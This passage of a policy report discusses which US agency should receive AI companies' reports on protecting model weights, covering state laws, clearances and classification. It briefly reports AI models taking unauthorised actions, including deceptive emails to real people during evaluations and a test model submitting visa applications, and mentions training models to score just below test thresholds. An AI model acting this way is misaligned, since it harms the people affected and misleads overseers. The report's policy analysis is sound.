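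Overlapping laws are also a problem. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, says that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state laws with a single federal one. California and New York have both prepared for an eventual federal system. They can let a company meet their incident rules by following federal rules that are at least as strict, although New York would still want a copy of each report.

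SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duties, American companies would again tell officials about their internal models only voluntarily, at least where EU law does not apply.

### What compulsion gains and costs

The main advantage of a legal duty is that companies cannot decline it, whereas they can decline an agreement with CAISI. SB 53 applies to every company above its thresholds, including any that want to hide information.

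Legally required answers are comparable only if a government writes the questions. In California, each company chooses what its framework promises and how it assesses internal risk, so an official who reads five companies' quarterly summaries might not be able to rank their security. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the same subjects, which should make their answers easier to compare. New York could also make answers easier to compare by using a standard form.

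Fines add pressure, but they can be much larger in the EU than in the two states. A company with revenue of $10 billion would risk $1 million for a first violation in California or New York and up to $300 million in the EU. A company that badly wanted to hide something might accept the American fine as a business expense. A false report would still be riskier than a vague one, because California and New York both forbid materially misleading statements about how a company follows its framework.

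Legal duties also make vague frameworks more attractive to companies, because both states can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. If Larkfield promises that two people will approve every use of its weights, it risks a fine whenever an engineer uses them without both approvals. It can avoid that risk by promising only to "consider" such approvals. Many companies already word their frameworks this way.

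A company may also become less forthcoming when the official reading its answers can punish it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to describe their containment failures to an institution that may soon investigate them, which gives them a strong reason to answer only what it asked. But the AI Office also found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, which suggests that they were less than fully candid even before the formal requests. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows whether the answers to those requests were better.

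Reporting takes work, though the burden is easy to exaggerate. After a serious incident, a company might have to report to New York within three days, to the EU within two to 15 days and to California within 15 days, while its staff were still trying to contain the damage. A single form that all three governments accepted would remove much of this work. Quarterly figures should take less work to produce, because a well-run security team would want to know how many people can read the company's weights even if no government asked.

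A law could keep companies more candid if it punished them for missing or false reports but not for bad results. The states' bans on misleading statements already work roughly this way, but their fines for breaking a framework punish bad results. Under such a law, Larkfield could be fined for hiding that its testers had stolen the weights, but not for admitting it. Larkfield would still have to trust the agency that received the report, which would be difficult if the same agency could block its next model.

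## Choosing who receives the information and who oversees them

The United States has no obvious home for security reports from AI companies. By October 2026 at least seven federal offices had some claim on the companies' attention:

- CAISI is industry's official point of contact and tests models.
- The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Treasury is responsible for the clearinghouse for software flaws.
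- CISA helps develop the classified tests, and its parent department is supposed to set up an ISAC for AI.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, has asked companies to delay testing abroad.
- The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force.
- Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build that group's reporting system for AI companies.

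Michael's system comes closest to a channel for security reports. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). A system for urgent warnings would not automatically collect quarterly figures on who can read the weights, though one office could do both. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, so the choice of recipient is still open.

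### The candidates

| Recipient | Technical skill | Secure facilities | Power over companies | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong on what models can do, less proven on guarding them | Can test in classified settings | None of its own | Its parent department can take products offline |
| NSA AI Security Center | Strong on foreign hackers and on testing defences | Extensive | The NSA's director designates models | A secretive agency that also spies |
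| CISA | Experienced, but short of staff | Its industry forum shares unclassified information | Little over AI companies | May be too weak to do the job |
| Designated sector agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the law | Agencies would compete for the role |
| ISAC | Knows its members' problems | Would need to build or borrow them | None | Members are rivals |
| Joint centre | Could combine several agencies' skills | Would need a host that has them | Depends on who takes part | Many agencies could see the reports |

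CAISI knows the models best, but it has mostly tested what they can do, not whether they could be stolen. It is also part of the Commerce Department, whose export controls took two Anthropic models offline in June. CAISI doesn't impose those controls, but a company would want assurance that the officials who do couldn't see its report.

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to serve the defence industry. The centre shares threat intelligence, publishes guidance and tests companies' defences. Mitch and colleagues think that the NSA or CISA may be better suited than CAISI to work based on intelligence. The NSA could use classified systems to compare a company's weaknesses with what foreign hackers are doing. However, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a list of unfixed flaws in widely used products would interest its hackers as well as its defenders. Companies would need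 a firm promise about how the agency would use such a list.

Some politicians object to giving the NSA this role at all. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes her argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

CISA looks like the natural choice on paper. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a forum for government and industry, already collects companies' reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, analyses them and removes names before sharing them. CISA's testers also once spent eight months simulating a foreign state's attack on a federal agency's network, while a typical commercial test lasts two or three months.

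CISA has since lost much of its capacity. The Trump administration cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quoted Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, as saying CISA lacked "the bench strength" to take part in planning for AI. Experts told Geller that leaving CISA out of the Super Intelligence Force could hamper the group's work with critical infrastructure operators.

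Formally designating AI as critical infrastructure might restore some of CISA's standing. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns agencies to look after them. In August, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI as a sector, with CISA in the lead. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the proposal's definition expressly includes model weights. A co-author of the proposal pointed out that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross departments.

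Companies in a designated sector can get free incident response, security software and threat intelligence, so designating AI as one would give AI companies a reason to cooperate. But Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war. The designation also would not replace the staff CISA has lost.

### The case for one lead agency

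Mitch and colleagues illustrate their case for a single lead agency with an invented phishing campaign against AI companies. Intelligence agencies write a tearline about the campaign, and the lead agency sends it to every company's security team. Each company looks for signs of the attack and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency then combines the reports, removes the names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies. Companies that found something receive more detail.

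This works because one office sees every answer. If two companies replied to the FBI and three to CISA, neither agency would know that the campaign had reached all five.

With security reports, another reason for a single recipient is that every office that holds a copy is a target. If each office had a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, and the risks were independent, sharing it with seven offices instead of one would raise the chance of at least one leak to about 13%.

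The drawback is that the government depends on one agency. If it had chosen CISA in 2024, its only channel would later have lost a third of its staff. Technical skill is less of a problem, because the lead agency can borrow it. For example, CAISI could hold the reports and ask the NSA for a team to test one company's defences, without giving the NSA the other companies' files.

### Separating help from punishment

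Companies may not want government testers on their networks. Mitch and colleagues note that a company could fear more government scrutiny if the testers found a weakness. In October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force gave companies reason to worry when they said, with the reporting system still to be built, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

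Penalties for late notification encourage companies to report problems. Penalties for inadequate correction are riskier, because a company might avoid them by understating the problem. A company that has to send both its notifications and its correction reports to the same officials will think about penalties whenever it reports. This is the main reason to send the reports to an office that can help but cannot punish. E-ISAC tries to be such an office by keeping its work separate from NERC's enforcement.

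Complete separation would go too far. Suppose Larkfield's testers stole its weights by the same route four quarters in a row, and Larkfield turned down every offer of help. Somebody should then be able to order Larkfield to fix the problem, and an enforcement agency can do that only if it knows about the problem.

The government could instead list the few situations in which the helping office must refer a company to an enforcement agency. These might be a missing report, a false report, and a serious weakness the company failed to fix by an agreed deadline. Everything else would stay with the helping office, and the company would know in advance what it risked by reporting honestly.

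### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

IT-ISAC, the existing body for information technology companies, objected that the government did not need a new organisation. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that another of those tools, phishing, has no ISAC of its own. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats with its members, and the government can already share intelligence through it. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new body might compete with it for members and attention, but officials took its concern about duplication seriously.

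In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was circulating among the agencies, which were considering several options. He gave no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he did not want to duplicate what companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he also told an industry audience the government wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later set up a parallel group. There has been no public sign of a launch since.

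The plan may also have targeted the wrong companies. It describes the AI-ISAC's purpose as sharing threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) takes this to mean power companies, banks and others that use AI, rather than the companies that develop it. IT-ISAC's objection also concerns attackers who use AI. Neither the plan's wording nor the objection deals directly with spies stealing an unreleased model.

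Later descriptions of the AI-ISAC are broader. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government. Even so, officials have kept returning their attention to users. When the Super Intelligence Force discussed reporting in November, one topic was how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that used AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), citing Reuters.

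Banerjee and Aarne propose centring the AI-ISAC on developers. Its members would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, four data centre operators, and four government bodies (the NSA, FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). It would cover ordinary hacking as well as attacks on training. Existing protections from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, may not extend to information about such attacks, so Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to create an explicit exemption.

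Mitch and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, a special interest group for AI developers inside IT-ISAC. They would support a new body only if the companies showed strong demand for one, because the government has created many sharing forums that companies hardly used.

Either version could pass on warnings well, but neither should receive full security reports, because Larkfield would then be telling its competitors that three contractors could read its weights.

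### A fusion center

A fusion center brings people from several organisations together to combine what they know. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed one for AI threats after the government's dispute with Anthropic in June. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that the two sides had no standard process or shared set of facts, so they improvised the rules. Anthropic said that only a narrow jailbreak had set off the shutdown.

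Hersman expects the next crisis to be harder. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials already exchange unclassified information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and the government and AI companies have no established way to share information about them. The government also classifies most of what it knows about who might attempt one. If a model became dangerously good at biology, the company would understand the model and the government would understand the threat, but neither could combine that knowledge. Hersman notes that three research institutes have made similar proposals, including one for a single "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

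The proposal is mainly about the misuse of models, but it could also help prevent theft, because the same cleared staff could compare a foreign group's plans with a company's weaknesses the day they learned of either. If intelligence agencies heard that a group was recruiting contractors at AI companies, an analyst who had seen Larkfield's return would know whom to call.

However, a joint centre would make it harder to limit who reads the reports. An official on loan from an enforcement agency would still know what a company had admitted, even if the centre's rules forbade passing it on. To reduce this risk, the host agency could keep the reports and let other members ask specific questions. Companies might also hesitate to join so soon after the June shutdown, which Hersman says left trust between the two sides "running low".

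### Passing reports to other agencies

The recipient will sometimes need to share what it learns, but other agencies rarely need a whole report. If the FBI were investigating a suspected spy at Larkfield, it would need to know what that person could access, but not how often Larkfield's testers had stolen the weights. The NSA would need the names of flawed products so it could watch for hackers exploiting them, and the Commerce Department's export officials would need nothing from the report.

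The recipient could release individual items for stated purposes, log each release, and tell the company about it unless that would harm an investigation. The log would deter casual sharing and help trace a leak.

### Sharing with allies

Allied governments have their own reasons to want this information. Google DeepMind is based in London, where British security officials are better placed than American ones to notice a foreign agent approaching its staff. AI companies also already work with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models before release since 2023 under voluntary arrangements.

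In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute their new models until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible.

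The request was to delay access to models, not ban it, and it did not cover security reports. But a government that wants to see a new model before its closest allies do is unlikely to welcome a company sending those allies a list of the company's security weaknesses.

The institute's own tests give some reason not to assume that an expert recipient is always a safe one. In July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It published the findings itself, which is evidence of its openness, and Nolan reports that it is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

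The White House has less control over what the European Union learns. A company can agree to delay a voluntary test by the British institute, but it risks a fine if it ignores the European Commission's formal questions about how it prevents the theft of its models. An American request for secrecy could therefore leave the Commission's AI Office better informed than the British institute, even though the institute has more experience testing these companies' models.

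A narrower arrangement might suit both sides. With the company's agreement, the American recipient could warn an ally about a particular weakness or suspect in that ally's territory without sharing the rest of the report. The ally would do the same in return. Fewer people would see the information than if full reports were shared, but the arrangement would depend on the American recipient realising what the ally needed to know.

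### The dispute over the secret framework

The White House has not published the August framework for reviewing models, and the arguments about that decision also apply to security reports. In September, 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress.

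The signatories argue that secrecy favours large companies. A framework that only the largest companies have seen could help them shape the rules and entrench their models. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and those that publish their weights were largely left out of the August briefings. Some told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model, and said they feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

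Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret Shared Only with Tech* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The coalition also says Congress needs to see the framework because it is considering laws on the same subject.

Finally, unpublished rules give officials leverage. The coalition warns that the review gives them the power to deny or restrict public access to a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The June shutdown makes this fear more credible, since Anthropic lost two products for 18 days over a problem whose seriousness it disputed. If the same officials held a company's security reports, they could use an embarrassing entry to justify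 a decision they had made for other reasons. Without a published standard, the company would struggle to prove that they had done this.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. The June order allows it to classify the tests for cyber capabilities. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials most. The coalition accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts, but it asks for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

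The government could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the rules for security reports and keeping the reports themselves secret. The reports would help a thief a great deal, but a thief would gain almost nothing from knowing that every company above a certain size must report quarterly, which office reads the reports, and when that office may share them. The government could therefore publish nearly all of these rules, with fewer exceptions than it needs for the capability tests.

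### Watching the recipient

The choice of which body receives the information largely determines who oversees that body. The congressional intelligence committees oversee the NSA, mostly behind closed doors. Other committees oversee the Commerce Department and CISA, and hold more of their hearings in public. A joint centre could have no clear overseer if several committees each assumed that another was responsible, so the law or order that created it should name one.

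Committees can question officials in private, demand documents and cut budgets, whereas individual members can do little more than ask. For example, the administration had no obligation to act when Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to it in October to urge federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

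Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal departments, have a good record of finding faults in programmes like these. The public knows about the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing because the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published participant numbers in its reviews. Mitch and colleagues cite another inspector general, who found in 2024 that the government's audits of how health companies protect patient records were too narrow. The number of investigators enforcing the rules on protecting those records had fallen by 30% since 2010, while breaches and complaints had risen.

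But these audits often come late. Mitch and colleagues describe a review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Regular audits by GAO, which works for Congress, would be harder for an administration to stop.

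Public reports can help if they describe the recipient more than the companies. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. There are so few large developers that readers may still guess which one had an incident. The federal recipient could more safely publish information that would not help a thief: how many companies reported on time, how many officials read the reports, how often it passed items to other agencies, how many offers of help companies accepted, and whether it had suffered a leak of its own.

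Fixed rules for entry would reduce both favouritism and pressure. A published threshold, based on computing power or spending, would determine which companies had to report or could ask to join. Officials could not exclude a small company by failing to invite it, or excuse a large one because it had allies in the White House. A company would gain little by building a smaller model to stay below the threshold if all it avoided was a security report.

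Outsiders could also have a formal role. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the six companies that signed September's joint commitment to set up a body to regulate themselves. Nguyen points out that the equivalent body for American stockbrokers is harder for a few firms to control because it has thousands of members and an independent board. He would therefore add hospitals and financial firms that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups to the AI body, and let them take complaints to a government overseer. He would also let allies such as the British institute comment.

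A body run mainly by six companies would be a poor recipient for security reports, but Nguyen's idea of outside members could work for a small board that oversees the recipient. The board could check the log of releases and hear complaints from companies that believe an agency misused their reports. Its members would have to see some of the reports to judge those complaints, so the outside members would need clearances if the government classified the reports.

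## Clearing people and facilities

Whether people need a clearance to read a security report depends on whether the government can classify it. The government normally cannot classify a company's own security plan, but it can classify what it adds, such as intelligence about hackers who want Larkfield's weights or an official assessment of whether they would succeed.

### What the government can classify

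Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules. According to the text on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, an official can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify information.
- The US government owns the information, controls it, or produced it (or had someone produce it).
- The information falls into one of eight categories. One of them covers weaknesses in systems, infrastructure and plans that relate to national security.
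- Its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way that the official can describe.

A list of weaknesses in Larkfield's security could well fall into that category, and leaking it could do damage. But Larkfield wrote its security plan for its own use and owns it. Giving an agency a copy probably doesn't put the plan under government control either, because "control" has long meant the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. A quarterly return is a harder case. If Larkfield fills in a form only because an agency asked, someone could argue that it produced the return for the government.

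There are several ways in which classified information could still arise from a company's reports:

- An NSA analyst might read Larkfield's plan and conclude that a particular foreign group could defeat it. The NSA produced that conclusion, so it can classify it. The same goes for the findings of government testers, which Larkfield's own engineers might then have no right to read.
- Officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something the separate items don't. A table that ranked five AI companies by how easily a thief could rob them might qualify.
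- A government contractor that produces something it thinks needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.
- The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. If a model revealed such information during a test, the company could not treat the transcript as its own.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. When only a small part of a document is classified, they should put that part in a separate addendum if they can. An agency could therefore keep its assessment of Larkfield in a classified addendum, so that the engineers who supplied the figures could still discuss them with officials.

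Classification restricts sharing less than companies might expect. An agency that receives classified information can pass it to another agency without asking the originator, as long as the new readers have clearances and need the information. The originator can prevent this by marking the document so that recipients need the originator's permission to share it, and an agency that assessed Larkfield's defences should do so.

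### How a person gets a clearance

People cannot apply for their own clearances. An employer has to sponsor them, and a contractor can sponsor only staff whose access is essential to a classified contract, according to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, a guide from a recruitment site. The process then has five steps.

1. The employee completes a detailed questionnaire and gives fingerprints.
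2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations, checks the employee's history.
3. Adjudicators decide whether the employee is eligible. If they want to refuse a contractor's employee, an independent legal office reviews the case first.
4. The employee signs a nondisclosure agreement and can then see particular information if they need it for their work. This "need to know" test applies even to people with the highest clearances.
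5. Automated checks of official records continue for as long as the employee holds the clearance. This continuous vetting has largely replaced fresh investigations every five years.

DCSA gave its latest averages for contractors' staff at a meeting in September 2026, as ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reported.

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
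| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The longest wait is for adjudication, which follows the investigation. In March, a DCSA official attributed this to investigators working through their own backlog, which sent a large number of cases to the adjudicators, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system.

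Other official figures are lower but less useful to an AI company. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) gives government-wide averages of 92 days for Secret clearances and 205 for Top Secret. These averages exclude the slowest 10% of cases and include many military recruits. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) says that including recruits makes the averages very different from the figures for contractors. According to *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of the timeliness statistics it analysed were inaccurate and that the errors made the process look faster.

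Waits could grow again. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by mid-year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

The head of the legal office that reviews contractors' clearance cases told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations succeed. The rate may be lower for AI companies' staff, who probably have more foreign relatives and contacts than the average defence contractor's staff.

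### How a company gets a clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have access to classified information. It concerns the company's owners and managers more than its buildings. Under federal rules in the eCFR, a company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, and can do so only when the company needs classified information to take part in a contract or agreement. A security partnership with the NSA might count as an agreement even if the NSA bought nothing, which could help AI companies.

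The clearance process has tight deadlines for the company and none for the government, as Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, explains.

1. DCSA accepts the sponsorship and sends a welcome email, which starts the clock.
2. By day 20, the company submits charts of its ownership, its governance documents and a form about its foreign interests.
3. DCSA decides which managers, directors and owners need personnel clearances. The company must submit their applications and fingerprints by day 45.
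4. DCSA reviews foreign ownership and negotiates any safeguards it wants.
5. DCSA grants the facility clearance once the required people have theirs.

Every company needs a cleared senior manager, a cleared security officer and a cleared official in charge of insider threats. One employee can hold more than one of these posts, but the security officer and the insider threat official must be US citizens.

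DCSA does not publish an average time for facility clearances and tells companies that it is "unable to provide a timeline". It handles about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing. It aims to complete its vetting for 90% of packages within 14 days of receiving them, but a company whose managers don't yet have clearances will have to wait for those as well.

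A facility clearance would reveal little about how well a company protects its models. DCSA reviews how companies protect classified material, and model weights that a company developed for itself normally aren't classified. DCSA also reviews only about half of the 9,370 facilities that need an annual assessment. About 5,000 facilities hold no classified material, and a single office supervises them remotely. An AI company that only wanted to hear classified warnings would probably be in that group.

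A company also can't use the clearance system just to vet its staff. DCSA stops processing applications from companies that need background checks but don't need access to classified information. Larkfield therefore couldn't seek clearances just to have the government investigate the two people who can read its weights but whose background checks aren't complete. Mitch and colleagues suggest vetting AI companies' staff through a separate programme, like those the government already runs for transport workers.

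### Foreign owners and investors

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest can direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a contract, according to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. DCSA's *Mitigation Process* states that a company cannot get a facility clearance if there is good reason to think foreign dominance over its management could harm its classified work.

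The size of a foreign investor's stake matters less than it used to. Since 2015, DCSA has assessed risk more broadly, according to White & Case's *FOCI Update*. A small investor with a veto on the board could therefore cause more difficulty than a large one with no say in decisions. Jones notes that an investor with such a veto counts as one of the company's key managers, even if they never use it. DCSA then decides whether to require the investor to get a clearance or let the board formally exclude them from classified matters.

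The paperwork would be heavy for an AI company with customers in many countries. One question on the foreign interests form covers any agreement with a foreign person. Contractors complained at the March meeting that answering it took months of internal work on irrelevant commercial deals. A company must also report significant changes in foreign ownership within 30 days, so an AI company that often raised money abroad would have to keep updating its answers.

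A founder who cannot get a clearance is a bigger problem, because the company must have a cleared senior manager. DCSA can let a company exclude other managers and directors, but not the senior manager. Some companies set up a separate subsidiary for government work, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. This suits a company that wants to sell to the government, but it is less useful for protecting internal models. The subsidiary's cleared staff might learn of a plan to steal the weights but be unable to tell the people at the parent company who control the weights and the budget for guarding them.

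A company can also lose its sponsors. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reported that early in 2026 the Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued to lift the ban. A company new to classified work would struggle to find a sponsor under such a ban, even if it badly needed to know about foreign hackers. Until the dispute, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models on the Defense Department's classified networks, which it reached through the secure systems of Palantir and Amazon Web Services. A company can therefore supply a model for classified work without building its own classified systems.

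### Other ways to hear a warning

The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for selected people at companies that run critical infrastructure, even if those companies have no classified contracts. This is called the classified critical infrastructure protection program in the eCFR. AI is not a critical infrastructure sector, but information technology is, so an AI company could ask to join on that basis. The program suits a company that wants two or three people to attend briefings at a government office, but is less suitable for one that wants to store secret documents or clear a large team.

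The Cipher Brief article recommends giving AI companies briefings similar to the classified threat briefings that the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative gives infrastructure companies. These briefings are easier to arrange than an ongoing supply of documents because the company doesn't need its own secure room.

In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without clearances if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. An official could probably use this power if hackers were about to steal a model that could help build a biological weapon. Using it to give a general warning that a foreign government was interested in AI companies would be harder to justify.

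The simplest option is a tearline, a version of an intelligence report that leaves out the sources so that people with lower or no clearance can use it. It can reach every engineer who needs it on the same day. But engineers have less reason to believe a tearline's warning, because they cannot see how the government learned of the threat.

AI companies have asked for better access to the full reports. In March 2025, Anthropic asked the government to speed up industry clearances, according to Mitch and colleagues. It also proposed "systematic collaboration between frontier AI companies and intelligence community agencies", with both classified and unclassified channels. Faster investigations alone would not help much, because adjudication now takes more than half of the total wait. To help AI companies soon, the government would have to move their staff ahead of defence contractors in the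 adjudicators' queue.

### What a clearance doesn't solve

AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, but only US citizens can normally get a clearance. Naturalised citizens are eligible, though relatives abroad can slow their investigations. In rare cases, the government can give limited access to non-citizens with unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs. A company therefore could not clear its whole research staff, and trying to might divide colleagues who have to work together. It makes more sense to clear a few people in security and management.

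Those people also need a place to read the most sensitive intelligence, which has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room that the government has inspected and accredited. ISOO reports that contractors at the March meeting said accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. Readers need a further approval for this kind of intelligence, and contractors described that approval as slow. An Air Force pilot program has cut the time it takes by 60 to 80%, so some of the delay seems avoidable.

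Sharing secure rooms could reduce the need to build new ones. Congress created a pilot programme under which small defence contractors and universities can do secret and top-secret work on a provider's systems instead of building their own. A leading AI company might be too big to qualify, but the government could extend the idea to a shared room near several AI companies. Mitch and colleagues point out that Google already handles classified data, whereas newer AI companies may lack the facilities.

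The most awkward problem arises after the briefing, when the people who need to act on the information aren't cleared to hear it. Suppose Larkfield's head of security learns from a secret report that hackers are exploiting a flaw in the software that contractors use to log in, but the engineers who could fix it have no clearances. The head of security can't rephrase the warning for them, because a summary of classified information is itself classified, and someone who discloses it carelessly could lose their clearance. The head of security could order an urgent update of all log-in software without explaining why, but even that might reveal what the government knew.

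Mitch and colleagues warn that relying on clearances limits how widely information can be shared inside a company. If an agency briefed Larkfield's head of security without providing a tearline, a version of the secret report that can be shared more widely, Larkfield might know about the flaw but be unable to fix it. Only the government can remove this problem, by writing the tearline at the same time as the secret report.

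### Larkfield clears a small team

Suppose the NSA agrees to sponsor Larkfield. The company's chief executive and its head of security, who also handles insider threats, apply for Top Secret clearances. Three security engineers will apply once the company has its own clearance. The dates below assume DCSA's latest averages still hold.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | DCSA accepts the sponsorship |
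| 24 January 2027 | Ownership and governance documents due |
| 28 January 2027 | The two managers start their applications |
| 18 February 2027 | Deadline for their applications and fingerprints |
| 25 May 2027 | Investigations end |
| 28 September 2027 | Managers get their clearances, and Larkfield gets its own if DCSA has settled everything else |
| 28 May 2028 | Engineers get their clearances |
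| September 2028 to March 2029 | Larkfield's SCIF opens, if it sought accreditation in September 2027 |

This timetable is optimistic. Larkfield needs both managers, and if each has a 60% chance of finishing by the average date, there is only a 36% chance that both will. If each of the five applicants has the usual 98% chance of approval, there is about a 10% chance that at least one won't be approved. DCSA might also return Larkfield's ownership documents, as it does with most packages.

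Larkfield could save time by hiring a head of security who already had a clearance, since someone who has held one within the past 24 months may not have to start again. DCSA can also grant a temporary facility clearance, but only if the managers have at least temporary clearances and any foreign ownership problems have been resolved.

Now suppose that in March 2027, while both managers are still waiting, intelligence officers learn from an informant that a foreign group is getting into AI companies through contractors' accounts. The secret report names the group, describes the informant's access and lists the companies that the group wants to rob. The tearline might read:

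> Hackers are exploiting a flaw in a remote log-in product that AI companies use. Install the February update today. Check contractors' accounts for log-ins from new devices since 1 February. Reply within 48 hours, even if you find nothing.

It would also name the product and give technical signs of the attack. Larkfield's engineers, including those who aren't US citizens, could act on it that afternoon. They wouldn't learn who the hackers were or that Larkfield was on the list, neither of which they'd need to know to install an update.

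The chief executive would miss more. Knowing that a foreign state had chosen Larkfield as a target might persuade them to spend far more on security, or to remove the three contractors' access to the weights. A tearline that left out the list of targets would not justify either step. The agency could add a sentence saying that Larkfield faced a higher risk than most companies, if that wouldn't expose the informant. Otherwise the chief executive would have to wait for a clearance, or for a threat serious enough to justify an emergency briefing.

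Larkfield could therefore get most of the practical benefit of shared intelligence long before anyone there had a clearance, if agencies were willing to write good tearlines. Clearances would help most with large decisions about spending and staff. Two or three people could make those decisions, so clearing a bigger team would add less benefit than one might expect given the cost and delay.

### Vetting the officials

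A company that has to vet everyone who can access its model weights could reasonably ask that officials who read about its security weaknesses be vetted too. The law might not require these officials to have clearances, because much of what they read would be unclassified. The government should require clearances anyway, because a description of an unfixed flaw is equally useful to a foreign spy whether or not it is classified.

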